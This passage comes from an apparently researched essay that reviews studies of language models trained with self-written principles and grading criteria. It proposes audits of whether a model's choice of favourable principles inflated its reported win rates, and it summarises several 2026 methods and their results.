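Much of the uncertainty could be resolved without training another model. The most useful missing data are verdicts on principles that the new version didn't name. Prometheus could compare each pair of responses on all 29 principles in Llama's final list, in both orders. This would take about 31,000 calls and cost roughly $130 at the price per call in the essay audit. If Llama's win rate stayed near 69 per cent on the principles it hadn't named, choosing favourable principles would explain little of the gain. If it fell to around 50 per cent, the gain would be limited to what the model had chosen to improve. The list comes from Llama, so a full test would also need principles from elsewhere, as in the study design for the Crewe assistant.

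The responses already collected could answer several other questions:

- IFEval's own programs could check whether the new versions follow more of the instructions.
- Human ratings of a few hundred pairs, with the authors hidden, would show whether people agree with Prometheus about which response is more direct or more concise.
- Individual verdicts, published with the principle and both responses, would show whether the gains are concentrated on certain prompts and whether easier principles became more common.

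### Later methods

Several methods from 2026 also have models write their own criteria but measure the results differently. Yu and colleagues, for example, used IFEval's automatic checks. Their model that was rewarded for meeting its own criteria followed every instruction in 64.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 59.7 per cent for a baseline that reasoned freely before answering and was rewarded using ready-made criteria.

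The benefit of self-written criteria was less clear on open-ended tasks, where Yu and colleagues graded responses against criteria from experts. Responses satisfied 43.0 per cent of the experts' criteria when the reward used only the model's own list, 47.8 per cent when it used only ready-made criteria, and 50.1 per cent when it used both.

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria used for training separate from those used for evaluation. During training, their model compares several of its own responses and writes new criteria to distinguish between them. The final evaluation uses each benchmark's fixed criteria, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from a different model family than both the trained model and the training judge. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score across five benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 56.3, compared with 53.2 for the best alternative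 method.

Human annotators found eight invalid criteria among the 157 that the model had accumulated for 20 medical prompts. A frozen copy of the original model normally screens new criteria. When Guan and colleagues trained without this filter, 75 of 192 criteria were invalid. Annotators also compared the self-taught model's responses with those of a model trained on criteria from a separate generator. They preferred its responses on 42 per cent of 50 prompts and the other model's on 28 per cent, and declared the rest ties. With so few prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the model in training write its own grading criteria.

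In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's stated rules predict its behaviour. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and a second model uses the description to predict which requests the first will refuse. Training on the descriptions raised the accuracy of these predictions from 36 to 92 per cent. Nobody has to decide which response is better, so leniency towards a style matters less. But a rule can accurately predict behaviour without being a good rule. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb".

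A similar test would suit self-chosen principles. An outside judge could read a draft and its rewrite, then try to identify which principle on a list guided the change. If it couldn't, the principle probably did little to shape the rewrite.

In the follow-up study by Bell and colleagues, the models didn't choose their principles. The researchers set aside 16 principles for testing and used an evaluation judge from a different model family than the training judge. Across five models, the trained versions won 66.8 to 86.9 per cent of comparisons with untrained versions prompted to criticise and revise their answers. Win rates like those in Ramji and colleagues' study are therefore possible even when models don't choose favourable principles. However, the two studies' training methods differ too much for this to show how much of the gain Ramji and colleagues report is real.
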